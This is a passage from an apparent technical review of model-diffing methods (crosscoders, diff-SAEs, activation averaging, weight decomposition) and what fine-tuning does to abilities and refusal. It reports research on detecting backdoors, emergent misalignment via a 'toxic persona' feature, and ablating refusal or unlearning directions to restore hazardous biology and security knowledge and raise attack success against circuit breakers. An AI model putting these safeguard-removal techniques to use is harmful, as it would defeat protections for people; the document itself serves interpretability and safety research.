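Minder and colleagues trained both versions on layer 13 of the 26 layers in Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features and a mixture of web text and chats. The L1 version reported 3,176 chat-only features and 1,437 base-only ones, while BatchTopK reported 134 and 5. They repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models. A feature counts as false here if its ratio ν is above 0.6:

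| Models compared | Apparently new features, L1 | False | Apparently new features, BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, chat and medical | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after more reinforcement learning on reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none |

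In the last two rows, which cover later fine-tuning, BatchTopK found no features that only the fine-tuned model uses. Training on medicine or reasoning may mostly change existing features, but the zeros are weak evidence for this because BatchTopK is biased towards shared features. For example, it prioritizes a feature that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model, 1.2 in total, over one that lowers it by 1.0 in a single model. Minder and colleagues tried choosing the active features separately for each model, which produced more chat-only features but did not increase the number of genuine ones.

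To test whether the features matter for behaviour, they added the features' contributions to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured how far the predicted next words differed from those of the unmodified chat model, using the KL divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions. On 512 chats with Gemma 2 2B, using all the features closed 59% of the gap over full responses and 78% over the first nine tokens they scored. (They left out the very first token of each response.)

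The crosscoder still missed much of the difference between the two models. Over full responses, the part of the chat activations that it failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than its features did. Over the first nine tokens, that part closed less than half as much of the gap as the features did. A crosscoder may therefore be more useful for studying whether a model begins a refusal than for explaining everything in a long answer.

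In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the scores also predicted which features mattered most. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 highest-scoring features and tested each half separately. The more chat-specific half closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens, compared with 6% for the other half. In the L1 crosscoder, the more chat-specific half did about as well as the other half or worse. Ranking the L1 features by latent scaling instead nearly matched the BatchTopK result, so the L1 crosscoder contained useful features, but its scores did not identify them reliably.

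Several chat-only features were related to refusal. One responded to requests for harmful instructions, and another responded to prejudiced remarks but not at all to a question about how to build a bomb. This fits the evidence that a model can refuse in more than one way. About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the template tokens that mark conversation turns. Using the chat model's activations only at those tokens closed at least as much of the gap as using the more chat-specific half of the features. Some apparently new features may therefore relate more to the chat format than to any particular ability or safety behaviour.

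### New features and old features in new places

Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot tell a feature learned during post-training from an old feature that is now active in different contexts. This limits what a crosscoder can show about new abilities. Suppose a base model has a direction for apologies, which is active when the model reads a letter turning down a job applicant. Post-training could make the same direction active on requests for malware, where it is inactive in the base model. Because a crosscoder gives each feature a single strength for both models, it may create a separate chat-only feature for the malware requests, even though the direction is old.

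A researcher can check whether the chat model is reusing an old direction for a seemingly new feature by comparing the feature's vector with the base vectors of all the other features. A close match would suggest that it is. Another test is to add the vector to the base model's activations. If this produces the new behaviour, the base model's later layers could already respond to the vector. Neither check can prove that a feature is new, because the dictionary may not include the old version and the base model may need a larger multiple of the vector to produce the behaviour.

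There is even less evidence on weakened and removed features. Minder and colleagues focused on chat-only features and left the base-only and shared ones largely unexplored. They also found that activations in the Gemma chat model were larger overall, which lengthens the chat vectors and moves the scores of shared features towards the chat-only end. A feature that became weaker relative to the others could therefore score close to 0.5.

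### Dictionaries for one model or for the difference

The simplest alternative skips the two reconstructions and trains a sparse autoencoder on the difference h(chat) − h(base). *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) calls this a diff-SAE. On Gemma 2 2B, its features closed 88% of the output gap, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder's. The part of the difference it failed to reconstruct closed only 30%, again compared with about 60% for the crosscoder. A smaller diff-SAE, with as many features as the residual stream has dimensions (2,304), still closed 82%, so the advantage did not depend on a larger dictionary. Dumas and colleagues question whether crosscoders should be the default method. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares the same two designs on a model with 360 million parameters.

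A diff-SAE can detect losses as well as additions. In the two-dimensional example, attenuation changes the average activation on harmful prompts by (−1.5, 0) and removal changes it by (−3, 0), so in both cases the autoencoder could learn a feature that points against the old refusal direction. The difference alone does not show the signal's original size or how much of it remains, so the researcher has to check both models' activations to tell a partial loss from a complete one.

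Another option is to apply a dictionary trained on the original model to both models. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra fine-tuned the chat version of Gemma 3 1B on four tasks, one at a time, and used existing autoencoders to compare each result with the starting model. After training on logical inference, the raw activations at layer 22 had an average cosine of 0.960 with the originals. The cosine between the two sets of feature strengths was only 0.557 at that layer, compared with 0.874 at layer 7 and 0.830 at layer 13, so the features changed most at layer 22. After training on refusals, the gap between the two cosines at layer 22 was smaller, with 0.980 for the raw activations and 0.707 for the features.

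These figures conflict less than they seem to. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.96 are about 16 degrees apart, and the difference between them is 28% as long as either one. Activations also tend to share large components, which keep the raw cosine high whatever the text is about. The autoencoder separates out smaller components and sets a feature to zero when it falls below a threshold, so a slight change can switch a feature on or off. Part of the drop may come from features near their thresholds, or from an autoencoder that no longer fits the fine-tuned model well. Applying random changes of the same size to the activations would show how much of the drop could come from any change that large.

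To find the affected features, Chopra extracted the main directions along which the activations had moved. He then pushed the original activations along each direction by a typical amount and identified which features switched on or off. Some of these features had no obvious connection to the training task, which suggests that fine-tuning also disturbs unrelated features.

A fixed dictionary is good for detecting attenuation, because each feature's vector stays the same and the researcher can measure how strongly it responds before and after training. It is less useful for finding new directions, since it can only represent them as mixtures of old ones. Like any anchored measurement, it can also make rotation look like loss. An autoencoder trained only on the fine-tuned model can learn new directions, but it may have no feature for a signal that training removed.

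### Crosscoders for small changes and different architectures

Crosscoders have trouble with narrow fine-tuning, which may change only a small part of what the model does. They can activate a limited number of features per token, and features that both models use all the time reduce the error most. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserved 80% of the dictionary for features that the two models need not share. They then added a term to the training objective that makes these features predict the change in activations:

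‖(h(after) − h(before)) − Σⱼ fⱼ (dⱼ(after) − dⱼ(before))‖²

The sum includes only the reserved features, so the shared features cannot account for the change. The researchers also generated text on which the models were likely to differ. They had the original model answer 100,000 prompts and the fine-tuned model answer another 100,000, then ran both models on all the replies.

Researchers tested Delta-Crosscoder on 10 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, each deliberately given an unusual trait. Some had learned false claims about baking or an abortion vote, one gave hints about a secret word, one had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers, and six gave harmful advice. A method passed if it found a feature that was active on relevant text and changed the trait when the researchers steered with it. Delta-Crosscoder passed on all 10 models. Another method, which reserves part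 of its dictionary for shared features, passed on 6, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders passed on no more than 5.

A method for finding differences between models might also report differences that don't exist. To check for this, Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Every score fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and none of the features they tested affected behaviour. They describe the other methods' failures on the 10 models as false positives, but these failures were missed changes. The comparison on those 10 models therefore shows which method finds more of the known changes, not which one reports fewer false ones.

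In the models trained to give harmful advice, Delta-Crosscoder found a feature for the bad advice and another related to refusal. Adding the refusal feature made both the fine-tuned and the original model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it led to compliance with harmful ones. Since the feature also affected the original model, fine-tuning did not create the mechanism for refusal from scratch, but this result does not show whether training strengthened or weakened the feature.

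The method can find both strengthened and weakened features, because the added term treats increases and decreases alike. But Kassem and colleagues tested only the three highest-ranked features from one end of the range of scores. Strengthened and weakened features lie towards opposite ends, so a search for lost refusal would have to examine both ends.

The dedicated-feature crosscoder in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) divides its features in advance into one set for model A, one for model B, and a shared set. It rebuilds each model's activations from that model's own features and the shared ones. The two models can have residual streams of different widths, so the method can compare models from different developers.

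On artificial data with known answers, this design recovered more of the concepts that only one model had, but it generally raised more false alarms. Most of the exclusive features it found in real models did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, so Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the design as a first screening step. One useful find was an unexpected feature in GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a sandwich recipe on copyright grounds. Suppressing it stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly made up the text it was supposed to reproduce, so in this case turning off refusal did not reveal an intact ability to reproduce the text.

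An exclusive feature means only that one model has a direction with no linear counterpart in the other. The other model may still represent the concept. The dedicated-feature crosscoder is also poorly suited to measuring attenuation, because a weakened feature still exists in both models and so belongs in the shared set. Differences in length within that set mean little if the models have different architectures. In early trials on base models and their fine-tuned versions, Jiralerspong and Bricken ran into "mirror features", a problem already known from earlier work. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) later applied the design successfully to a model that had learned to use tools through reinforcement learning, and steering with a single exclusive feature was enough for the maximum effect.

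### Averaging the activation differences

Some changes are visible without any dictionary. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran each model before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text. At the middle layer, they averaged the difference between the two models at each of the first five tokens:

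δ = mean of (h(after) − h(before))

They then inserted δ into a prompt and looked at which tokens the model predicted, to convert δ into words. For a model trained on false facts about baking, these tokens included "culinary". They also steered the fine-tuned model with δ, and it wrote about cakes when they asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

An AI agent used these results to guess what 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters had learned. It identified the general subject in 91% of cases after asking the models five questions. An agent that could ask 50 questions but had no access to the activation results identified it in 39%. The researchers could still read the traces when they compared a narrowly fine-tuned chat model with its original base model, even though the differences then also included all the changes from post-training.

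The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cake, a model can reduce its error by representing cake a little whatever the text is about. To test this, the researchers replaced the component along δ with its value from the original model. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models they tested, while predictions on ordinary text improved in two. Adding ordinary text to the training data reduced the traces. With equal amounts of ordinary text and fine-tuning data, the agent no longer identified the subject on average, although some models also learned the false facts less well.

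Broad training of the kind that produces chat models left little or no trace. This affects how far the Delta-Crosscoder results apply, because many of its test models came from the same sources. A method that succeeds on all of them may still miss the smaller, more varied changes that ordinary fine-tuning makes.

Averaging mainly detects additions that appear on all text. It could detect a constant signal that training had removed, but it would probably miss weakened refusal, because the refusal direction is most active on harmful requests and web text contains few of them. A difference-in-differences comparison of harmful and harmless requests would solve this, but it requires choosing refusal in advance.

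### Reading the change in the weights

All these methods depend on the text that the models read. If a backdoor makes a model obey harmful requests only when a secret phrase appears, text without the phrase will not reveal it. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, start from the weights instead. For a weight matrix W, they calculate the change during fine-tuning and split it with a singular value decomposition:

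ΔW = W(after) − W(before) = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each term responds to activations along one input direction vᵢ and writes to one output direction uᵢ, with strength σᵢ. With LoRA, ΔW equals BA, so there are at most k such terms. In each layer, Zhong and Raghunathan took the 20 largest terms from each of two matrices, the one that writes the attention output to the residual stream and the one that writes the MLP output. They recorded the range of similarity between activations and each uᵢ during ordinary conversations, then flagged anything outside that range.

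In eight of nine experiments with backdoors, this method flagged at least 93% of the responses triggered by the secret phrase. In the ninth it flagged 67%, which the paper attributes to trigger words such as "2024" that were also common in the ordinary conversations. The false alarm rate stayed below 1%.

Zhong and Raghunathan's results on models trained to forget a topic bear more directly on the difference between suppression and removal. Their method flagged 91% of responses about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget the books, 95% of responses on harmful topics in a model with a defence called circuit breakers, and 36% of responses on hazardous biology and computer security in a version of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model. After they ablated the directions they had found, Zephyr regained 77% of its original performance on a test of hazardous biology and 39% on the computer security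 test, with little effect on its general knowledge.

Ablation cannot supply missing facts, so the recovered biology knowledge must have survived the training. This is strong evidence that the training suppressed the knowledge by adding something that kept the model from using it. The model trained to forget Harry Potter resisted the same treatment. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that its training edited the knowledge more deeply, but directions they did not try could also be responsible. Raising the attack success rate from 9.6% to 82.1% in the model with circuit breakers required both ablation and a short addition to the prompt, so the ablation may not account for the whole increase.

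They also applied the method to the changes between base and chat models. An AI model labelled each direction by summarising the conversations that lined up with it most and least. The word "refusal" appeared in 5.5% of the labels for Llama 3.1 8B, 5.4% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 1.6% for OLMo 7B. These percentages do not measure how strongly the models refuse. For example, no label mentioned politics, although political content made up about 2% to 4% of OLMo's post-training data.

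The decomposition finds large changes in the weights, but it does not show whether they strengthen or weaken a connection. A researcher can check this by calculating uᵢᵀ W(before) vᵢ, the strength of the same connection before fine-tuning. If this is positive, training has strengthened the connection. If it is −2 and σᵢ is 1.5, the connection has gone from −2 to −0.5, a quarter of its former size. This calculation describes only one connection, and whether that connection matters for refusal depends on how active vᵢ is on harmful requests, so the researcher still has to run the model on some.

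## What fine-tuning does to the representations behind new abilities

Claim (a) was that training amplifies directions tied to new abilities. A model that solves more mathematics problems after fine-tuning may have stronger versions of directions it already had. But it may also use an old direction for something new, apply an old skill at better times, or have learned a mechanism the original model lacked. Most of the evidence comes from models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters that developers trained to reason step by step before answering.

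### Four ways to gain an ability

How much a direction affects behaviour depends on how active it is and on what later layers do with it. As a rough model,

effect = strength × response

Suppose a direction has a strength of 2 and later layers have a response to it of 0.5, so its effect is 2 × 0.5 = 1. Doubling the strength doubles the effect, which is amplification. If the response is 0, increasing the strength can't produce the behaviour, so training has to change the later layers to respond to the direction, which gives the old direction a new use.

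Fine-tuning can improve the timing of a behaviour without changing the average strength of its representation. For example, a model might check its work after one step in ten both before and after training, but after training it checks the steps where it has probably made a mistake. Comparing average activations would miss this change. If fine-tuning instead creates a new mechanism, no direction from the original model produces the behaviour in either the original or the fine-tuned model.

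Researchers can distinguish these cases by steering both models:

| What training changed | Adding the direction throughout the original model's answer | Adding it to the original model only at the right moments | Adding the original model's direction to the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An old direction is stronger | behaviour appears | behaviour appears | behaviour increases |
| An old direction has a new use | no effect | no effect | behaviour increases |
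| The timing is better | behaviour appears, often where it doesn't help | performance improves | behaviour increases, often where it doesn't help |
| There is a new mechanism | no effect | no effect | no effect |

One ability can involve several of these changes at once.

### Stronger versions of old directions

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) cites a finding by Prakash and colleagues that fine-tuning strengthened a circuit that a model already used to track entities in a text.

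To find out how much a model can gain without any change to its existing layers, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, froze every weight in two models. They then trained one new vector per layer, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. The model adds these vectors to its residual stream at every token, whatever the problem is. The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks:

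| Model | Before training, sampling each token | Before training, always taking the likeliest token | With trained vectors, sampling | After full training, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 14.3 | 24.8 | 42.9 | 43.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 11.7 | 21.5 | 25.8 | 26.4 |

Measured from the sampled scores, the vectors reproduced about 97% of the gain from full training in Qwen and 96% in Llama. When the untrained models always chose the most likely token instead of sampling according to the probabilities, Llama achieved two thirds of that gain and Qwen about a third. So reinforcement learning worked partly by making the models less likely to pick a poor token.

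The last-layer vector is the easiest to interpret, because only the conversion into word scores comes after it. In Qwen, this vector alone produced about half the gain from full training. It mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of what the vector achieved. In Llama, the vector promoted "Step" instead, and the effect was weaker. The vector one layer earlier also promoted words such as "calculations" over "solution", which may keep the model from ending its reasoning too soon. The best single vectors in Qwen were in the middle layers and scored about 40, but how they work is less clear.

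The model's own layers stayed frozen, so they must already have been able to turn these signals into better answers. This favours amplification over a new mechanism. However, a trained vector can push activations in a direction the model never used by itself, so the result does not show that an existing direction became stronger. Full training could also reach the same score in a different way.

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for the features that full training strengthens. They saved 13 checkpoints while training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics and fitted one sparse autoencoder to the activations from all of them, so each feature kept the same direction throughout. Only about ten features changed substantially, and the largest changes were near the output. The strengthened features responded to arithmetic operators, the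 symbols around formulas, paragraph breaks and the start of a new step. The weakened ones responded more to the content of the problem, such as its objects and units.

The researchers scored the answers in two ways. A strict score required both a correct answer and the tags around it that training had rewarded, while a lenient score accepted a correct answer in any format. They then added the strengthened features to the original model:

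| | Original model | Original model with the features added | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict score | 5.0% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| Answers with the tags | 9.2% | 60.0% | 53.3% |
| Lenient score | 27.5% | 33.3% | 30.8% |

Adding the features reproduced the gain on the strict score, which is good evidence for claim (a). But the lenient scores are close enough that the differences could be chance. In this short training run, the model mostly learned to present answers in the right format.

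Amplification can also bring out unwanted behaviour. A model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with security holes, can start to misbehave on unrelated prompts, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers studied this in GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder to look for features that had become more active after fine-tuning, then steered the original model with those features.

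Of the features used to steer the original model, the one named "toxic persona" worked best at making it misaligned. In the pre-training data, this feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It also responded to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals), especially those that try to give the assistant a different character. The feature seems to represent a kind of character more than any particular bad act. Since steering worked on the original model, both the feature's direction and the later layers' response to it existed before the harmful fine-tuning. Narrow training can therefore strengthen a direction whose effects are much broader than the training task.

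### An old direction with a new use

Reasoning models often write "Wait" in the middle of a solution and try a different approach. Researchers call this backtracking. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied where this behavior comes from in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. DeepSeek made this model by distillation, training the base model Llama 3.1 8B to imitate reasoning written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

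Ward and colleagues had the distilled model write out 300 solutions, and GPT-4o marked the places where it backtracked. They then ran both the base and the distilled model on the same text. For each model, they calculated

v = (mean activation shortly before backtracking) − (mean activation over the whole set)

The activations came from layer 10, roughly 8 to 13 tokens before the model changed course. That is usually the start of the preceding sentence, so the vector could capture what leads to backtracking and not just the word "Wait". The two models' vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, an angle of about 42 degrees.

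Adding either vector to the distilled model made it backtrack more, and the base model's vector worked about as well as the distilled model's own. Neither vector made the base model backtrack.

This result is hard to explain by amplification alone. Strengthening the direction by hand in the base model appears to have no effect, but it should have had a similar effect if the base model already had a direction for backtracking and training had only strengthened it. Training must have changed what the later layers do when this direction is active. This could still be called amplification in the broad sense that the direction now has more effect on the output, but the direction presumably had a different function in the base model.

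It is unclear what the layer-10 vector represents in the base model. It does not directly raise the scores of words like "wait" or "but", and Ward and colleagues suggest that it represents something more abstract. The base model's vector came from text that the distilled model had written, so it may reflect something any good reader would notice, such as a doubtful step in the argument. A base model could represent that doubt without having learned to act on it.

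The direction is also only part of the explanation. It is active across much of the text, including where no backtracking follows, and the model sometimes backtracks without it. Adding random noise to the activations also made the distilled model write "Wait" more often, although adding the direction had a clearly larger effect. Ward and colleagues studied only one pair of models and describe their result as an existence proof.

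Learning to use images may involve a similar reuse of old features. LLaVA-MORE combines Llama 3.1 8B with a vision network, which turns an image into a series of vectors that the language model processes as if they were tokens. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026) further trained the original Llama's sparse autoencoders on LLaVA-MORE's activations, using 50,000 questions about images, and measured how far each feature's direction turned.

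They counted a feature as adapted if it responded to images and was among the quarter of features that had turned the most. About 5% of more than a million features met both conditions, though this share depends on the cut-off. Some of the turning may come from the new questions rather than from changes in the language model, because the autoencoders were trained further on a different kind of text.

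To find features for spatial reasoning, Naghashyar and colleagues compared ordinary questions with questions about where things are, such as what is behind or to the left of an object. They kept the adapted features that were more active on the spatial questions and that stayed active under neutral prompts, to rule out features that responded only to words like "left". The remaining features responded to questions about placement, relative position and orientation. A small group of attention heads in the middle layers activated them.

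Features whose directions have turned a long way are harder to classify than the backtracking direction, which worked in both models. Each of these features keeps its old entry in the autoencoder's dictionary, but the entry has a new direction. Training may have repurposed the old feature, or the autoencoder may have reused its entry for something new. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) extends the same kind of comparison to two other image-reading models, PaliGemma 2 and InternVL3.5-2B.

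### Better timing for old skills

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tested timing by building hybrids of a base model and a reasoning model trained from it. They first used a sparse autoencoder with only 5 to 15 features to sort the sentences in the reasoning model's solutions by kind of reasoning step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.

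Next, they trained one vector per category to steer the base model. They focused on the positions where the two models would write different next tokens, and adjusted the vectors until the base model's choices came closer to the reasoning model's. They also trained a small network to set how strongly to apply the vectors.

The hybrid then writes a solution one token at a time. If both models predict the same next token, it uses that token. If they disagree, the reasoning model's activations determine which category fits, and the hybrid adds that category's vector to the base model. The base model still chooses the token. The measure of success is

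share recovered = (hybrid score − base score) / (reasoning model's score − base score)

For example, Qwen2.5-32B scored 69.5% on a set of school mathematics problems, its version trained with reinforcement learning scored 97.2%, and the hybrid scored 95.5%. That recovers about 94% of the gap. These are the averages over three sets of mathematics problems:

| Base model | How the reasoning model was trained | Share of the gap recovered | Tokens steered |
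|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | reinforcement learning | 95% | 5–7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | reinforcement learning | 81% | 5–9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | reinforcement learning | 62% | 6–7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | reinforcement learning | 68% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | distillation | −2% | 12–16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | distillation | −3% | 13–18% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | distillation | 19% | 13–15% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | distillation | 20% | 23–24% |
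| Qwen2.5-32B (QwQ) | imitation, then reinforcement learning | 20% | 22–29% |

On average, the hybrid recovered 76% of the gap for reinforcement learning. The paper gives an average of 11% for distillation, which appears to include QwQ, since the four distilled models alone average about 8%. The fairest comparison is at 32 billion parameters, where all three reasoning models started from the same base model and ended with similar scores. The hybrid also recovered over three times as much of the gap for reinforcement learning at that size.

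Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has. To check that the details of the hybrids mattered, they altered those for the 1.5- and 32-billion-parameter models trained with reinforcement learning. The intact hybrids had recovered about 77% of the gap on two of the problem sets. Choosing categories at random reduced this to 20–28%, and using random vectors made the hybrids worse than the base models. Steering at random places eliminated the smaller hybrid's gains, while the larger one recovered 28% of the gap.

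Timing therefore matters, but the experiment does not show that it is all these models learned. The hybrid uses the finished reasoning model at every token, so it shows what a base model can do with that model's guidance. On the two harder sets of problems, the hybrids for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models recovered only 49% to 60% of the gap, so the high overall average depends partly on the small models and the easier problems.

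The constant vectors of Sinii and colleagues contain no information about when to do anything, yet they reproduced nearly all of the gain in two other models. In those models, adding the same vector throughout seems to have been enough, and the existing layers must have supplied any timing that was needed.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) comes closer to the hybrid's result with a simpler method. Reinforcement learning had raised the success rate of Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers generated solutions with the base model but inserted the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed. These replacements made up about 4% of the text and recovered 90.5% of the gain.

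A few decisions can account for most of the improvement, although 4% of a 1,000-token solution is still 40 decisions. Each token copied from the trained model also provides part of the answer, in addition to timing. Venhoff and colleagues avoided this by letting the base model choose its own words.

Repeated attempts also suggest that the skills already existed. Du, Tang and colleagues found 29 problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. When they let the original model try each one 64 times, it solved all 29 at least once. A single random attempt succeeded about 24% of the time. On these problems, training made correct solutions more likely, but the original model could already produce them.

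### Evidence for new mechanisms

Venhoff and colleagues attribute the low recovery for distilled models to new mechanisms. A distilled model is trained to imitate a teacher that may use methods the base model lacks, while reinforcement learning rewards solutions that the model generated itself. Recovery was higher for the larger distilled models, perhaps because larger base models can already use more of the teacher's methods.

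This evidence is indirect because it depends on the hybrid's failure, and Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that better vectors might have worked. But findings by Ward and colleagues, who studied one of the same pairs, Llama 3.1 8B and its distilled version, support the explanation. The base model did not respond to the backtracking direction, and the hybrid built on it recovered nothing. In the distilled model, the process seems to start with a direction already present in the base model and to rely on new mechanisms later.

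In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same mathematics problems, once by supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions and once by reinforcement learning. They then trained a crosscoder jointly on the base model and the two models trained from it. Supervised fine-tuning produced many features largely specific to the new model, whereas reinforcement learning produced few.

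Their crosscoder used the L1 penalty, which can make an old feature look new, so its count of new features is unreliable. The contrast between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning is more informative, since the same crosscoder measured both. It also matches how the models behaved. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on a common-sense test fell from 77.6% to 30.1% after supervised fine-tuning, but only to 76.1% after reinforcement learning.

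Shi and colleagues also found features behind the gains that reinforcement learning produced outside mathematics, 50 in the smaller model and 16 in the larger one. With these features turned off, the trained models failed 14% to 46% of the questions they had newly learned to answer. Turning the features up in the base models fixed 12% to 56% of earlier mistakes, which suggests that reinforcement learning amplified features the base models already had.

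However, the choice of questions makes these effects look larger. Changing the model can only lower its score on questions it originally answered correctly, and can only raise its score on those it got wrong. With four options per question, random guessing would correct a quarter of the wrong answers on average. Repeating the change with randomly chosen features would show how much of the effect is specific to these features.

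Longer reinforcement learning may produce gains that short training does not. When Du, Tang and colleagues trained their 1.5-billion-parameter model for another 2,000 steps, its lenient score rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so the model was getting more answers right, not just formatting them better. They also identified a small set of features that the model depends on for arithmetic. Removing them lowered its score on school mathematics problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features barely changed it.

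Adding these arithmetic features to the original model gained at most 6 points, compared with about 34 from reinforcement learning, which suggests that the features needed more than extra strength. The trained model keeps them active as it writes, whereas in the original model they fade. Du, Tang and colleagues infer that the ability depends on a process that maintains this activity, which a constant vector can't replace. Training may have created that process or made an existing one more persistent.

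Results from other work on reinforcement learning are mixed. The exclusive feature in the earlier tool-use study might be new, or it might be an old one that is active in new contexts. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) studied models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters that learned to play tic-tac-toe. It found that reinforcement learning changed which features were dominant in the middle layers but neither added nor removed information about the game's concepts. The researchers recorded activations only at the end of the prompt, so they would have missed any mechanism that operates while the model is reasoning.

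A direct test of whether fine-tuning creates new mechanisms would be to train a model on artificial data that requires a feature the model is known to lack at the start. Du, Tang and colleagues designed a benchmark of this kind but report no results from it. So far, the evidence that supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions creates new mechanisms is stronger than the evidence that reinforcement learning does.

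### What training leaves in place

Preference training can change how people rate a model while leaving its features much the same. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025) compared the chat version of Gemma 2 9B with a version given further preference training with a method called SimPO. People who compared answers on a public ranking site preferred the SimPO version overall. It also led in mathematics, but fell behind the chat version after a correction for writing style.

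None of the 114,688 features in a BatchTopK crosscoder were exclusive to either model. For most features, the two models' vectors differed in length by less than 40%. These results are similar to those for medical and reasoning training in the previous section, and the same caution applies.

Boughorbel and colleagues then compared each version with the original base model. They found 113 features exclusive to the ordinary chat model and 92 exclusive to the SimPO version, and used an AI model to sort them by topic. The paper reports that safety features increased by 32.8% and instruction-following features by 151.7%, while features for managing false statements fell by 68.5%.

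These percentages make small differences in the number of features look large. They are shares of two different totals, and the safety shares correspond to 18 features in the chat model and 19 in the SimPO version. The change in instruction following fits an increase from two features to four, and the fall fits a decrease from four to one. Two crosscoders trained separately could easily differ by that much. The number of features is also a poor measure of how strongly they affect the model, so this is weak evidence that SimPO strengthened safety.

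The earlier stage of post-training, which turns a base model into a chat model, also leaves much unchanged inside the model. Du and colleagues investigated where Llama 3.1 8B stores facts, using pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". For every layer and token, they copied the activation from the true statement into the model while it processed the false one, and measured how far this moved the model's output towards "true".

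This produced a map of the places that matter for each model. Across seven datasets, the correlation between the base model's map and the instruct model's ranged from 0.98 to 0.998. Values in the lower half of the range were set to zero before the maps were compared, so these correlations mainly show that the same few places matter most in both models, and smaller differences could go unnoticed.

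The direction that separates true statements from false ones carried over just as well from the base model to the instruct model. A probe trained on the base model was 81% to 99% accurate on the instruct model's activations, within four percentage points of a probe trained on the instruct model. The base model's direction steered the instruct model's judgements nearly as well as the instruct model's own direction did, and sometimes slightly better.

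Post-training also added the new representations of facts described earlier, which often did not work in the base model. They may contain a new signal, or an old kind of signal in a form the base model can't use. Unlike the truthfulness direction, the base model's refusal direction did not transfer well to the post-trained model.

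## How post-training builds refusal from what the base model has

Claim (b) was that later fine-tuning weakens the directions that govern refusal. How this could happen depends on how those directions arose. If post-training only strengthened a mechanism that the base model already had, later training could undo the strengthening. If post-training connected an old signal to a new behaviour, later training could break the connection and leave the signal intact. Most of the evidence comes from models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters.

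### Two findings that seem to conflict

In an appendix, Arditi and colleagues ran four chat models and their base models on harmful and harmless instructions. They added a newline to the end of each instruction and compared the activation at that token with the chat model's refusal direction. In both base and chat models, activations aligned with that direction much more on harmful instructions than on harmless ones. They concluded that the base model already has this representation and that safety training repurposes it.

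Du and colleagues had earlier extracted a separate refusal direction from each model and found that post-training changes the direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, the base model's direction had a very low cosine similarity with the directions of two models post-trained from it.

The first experiment tests whether harmful and harmless prompts differ along the chat model's direction in the base model. The second tests whether that is the main way they differ. A little algebra shows how the answers can be yes and no. If r(base) is the difference between the base model's two averages, the gap along the chat model's unit direction is

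r̂(chat) · r(base) = ‖r(base)‖ × cosine between the two directions

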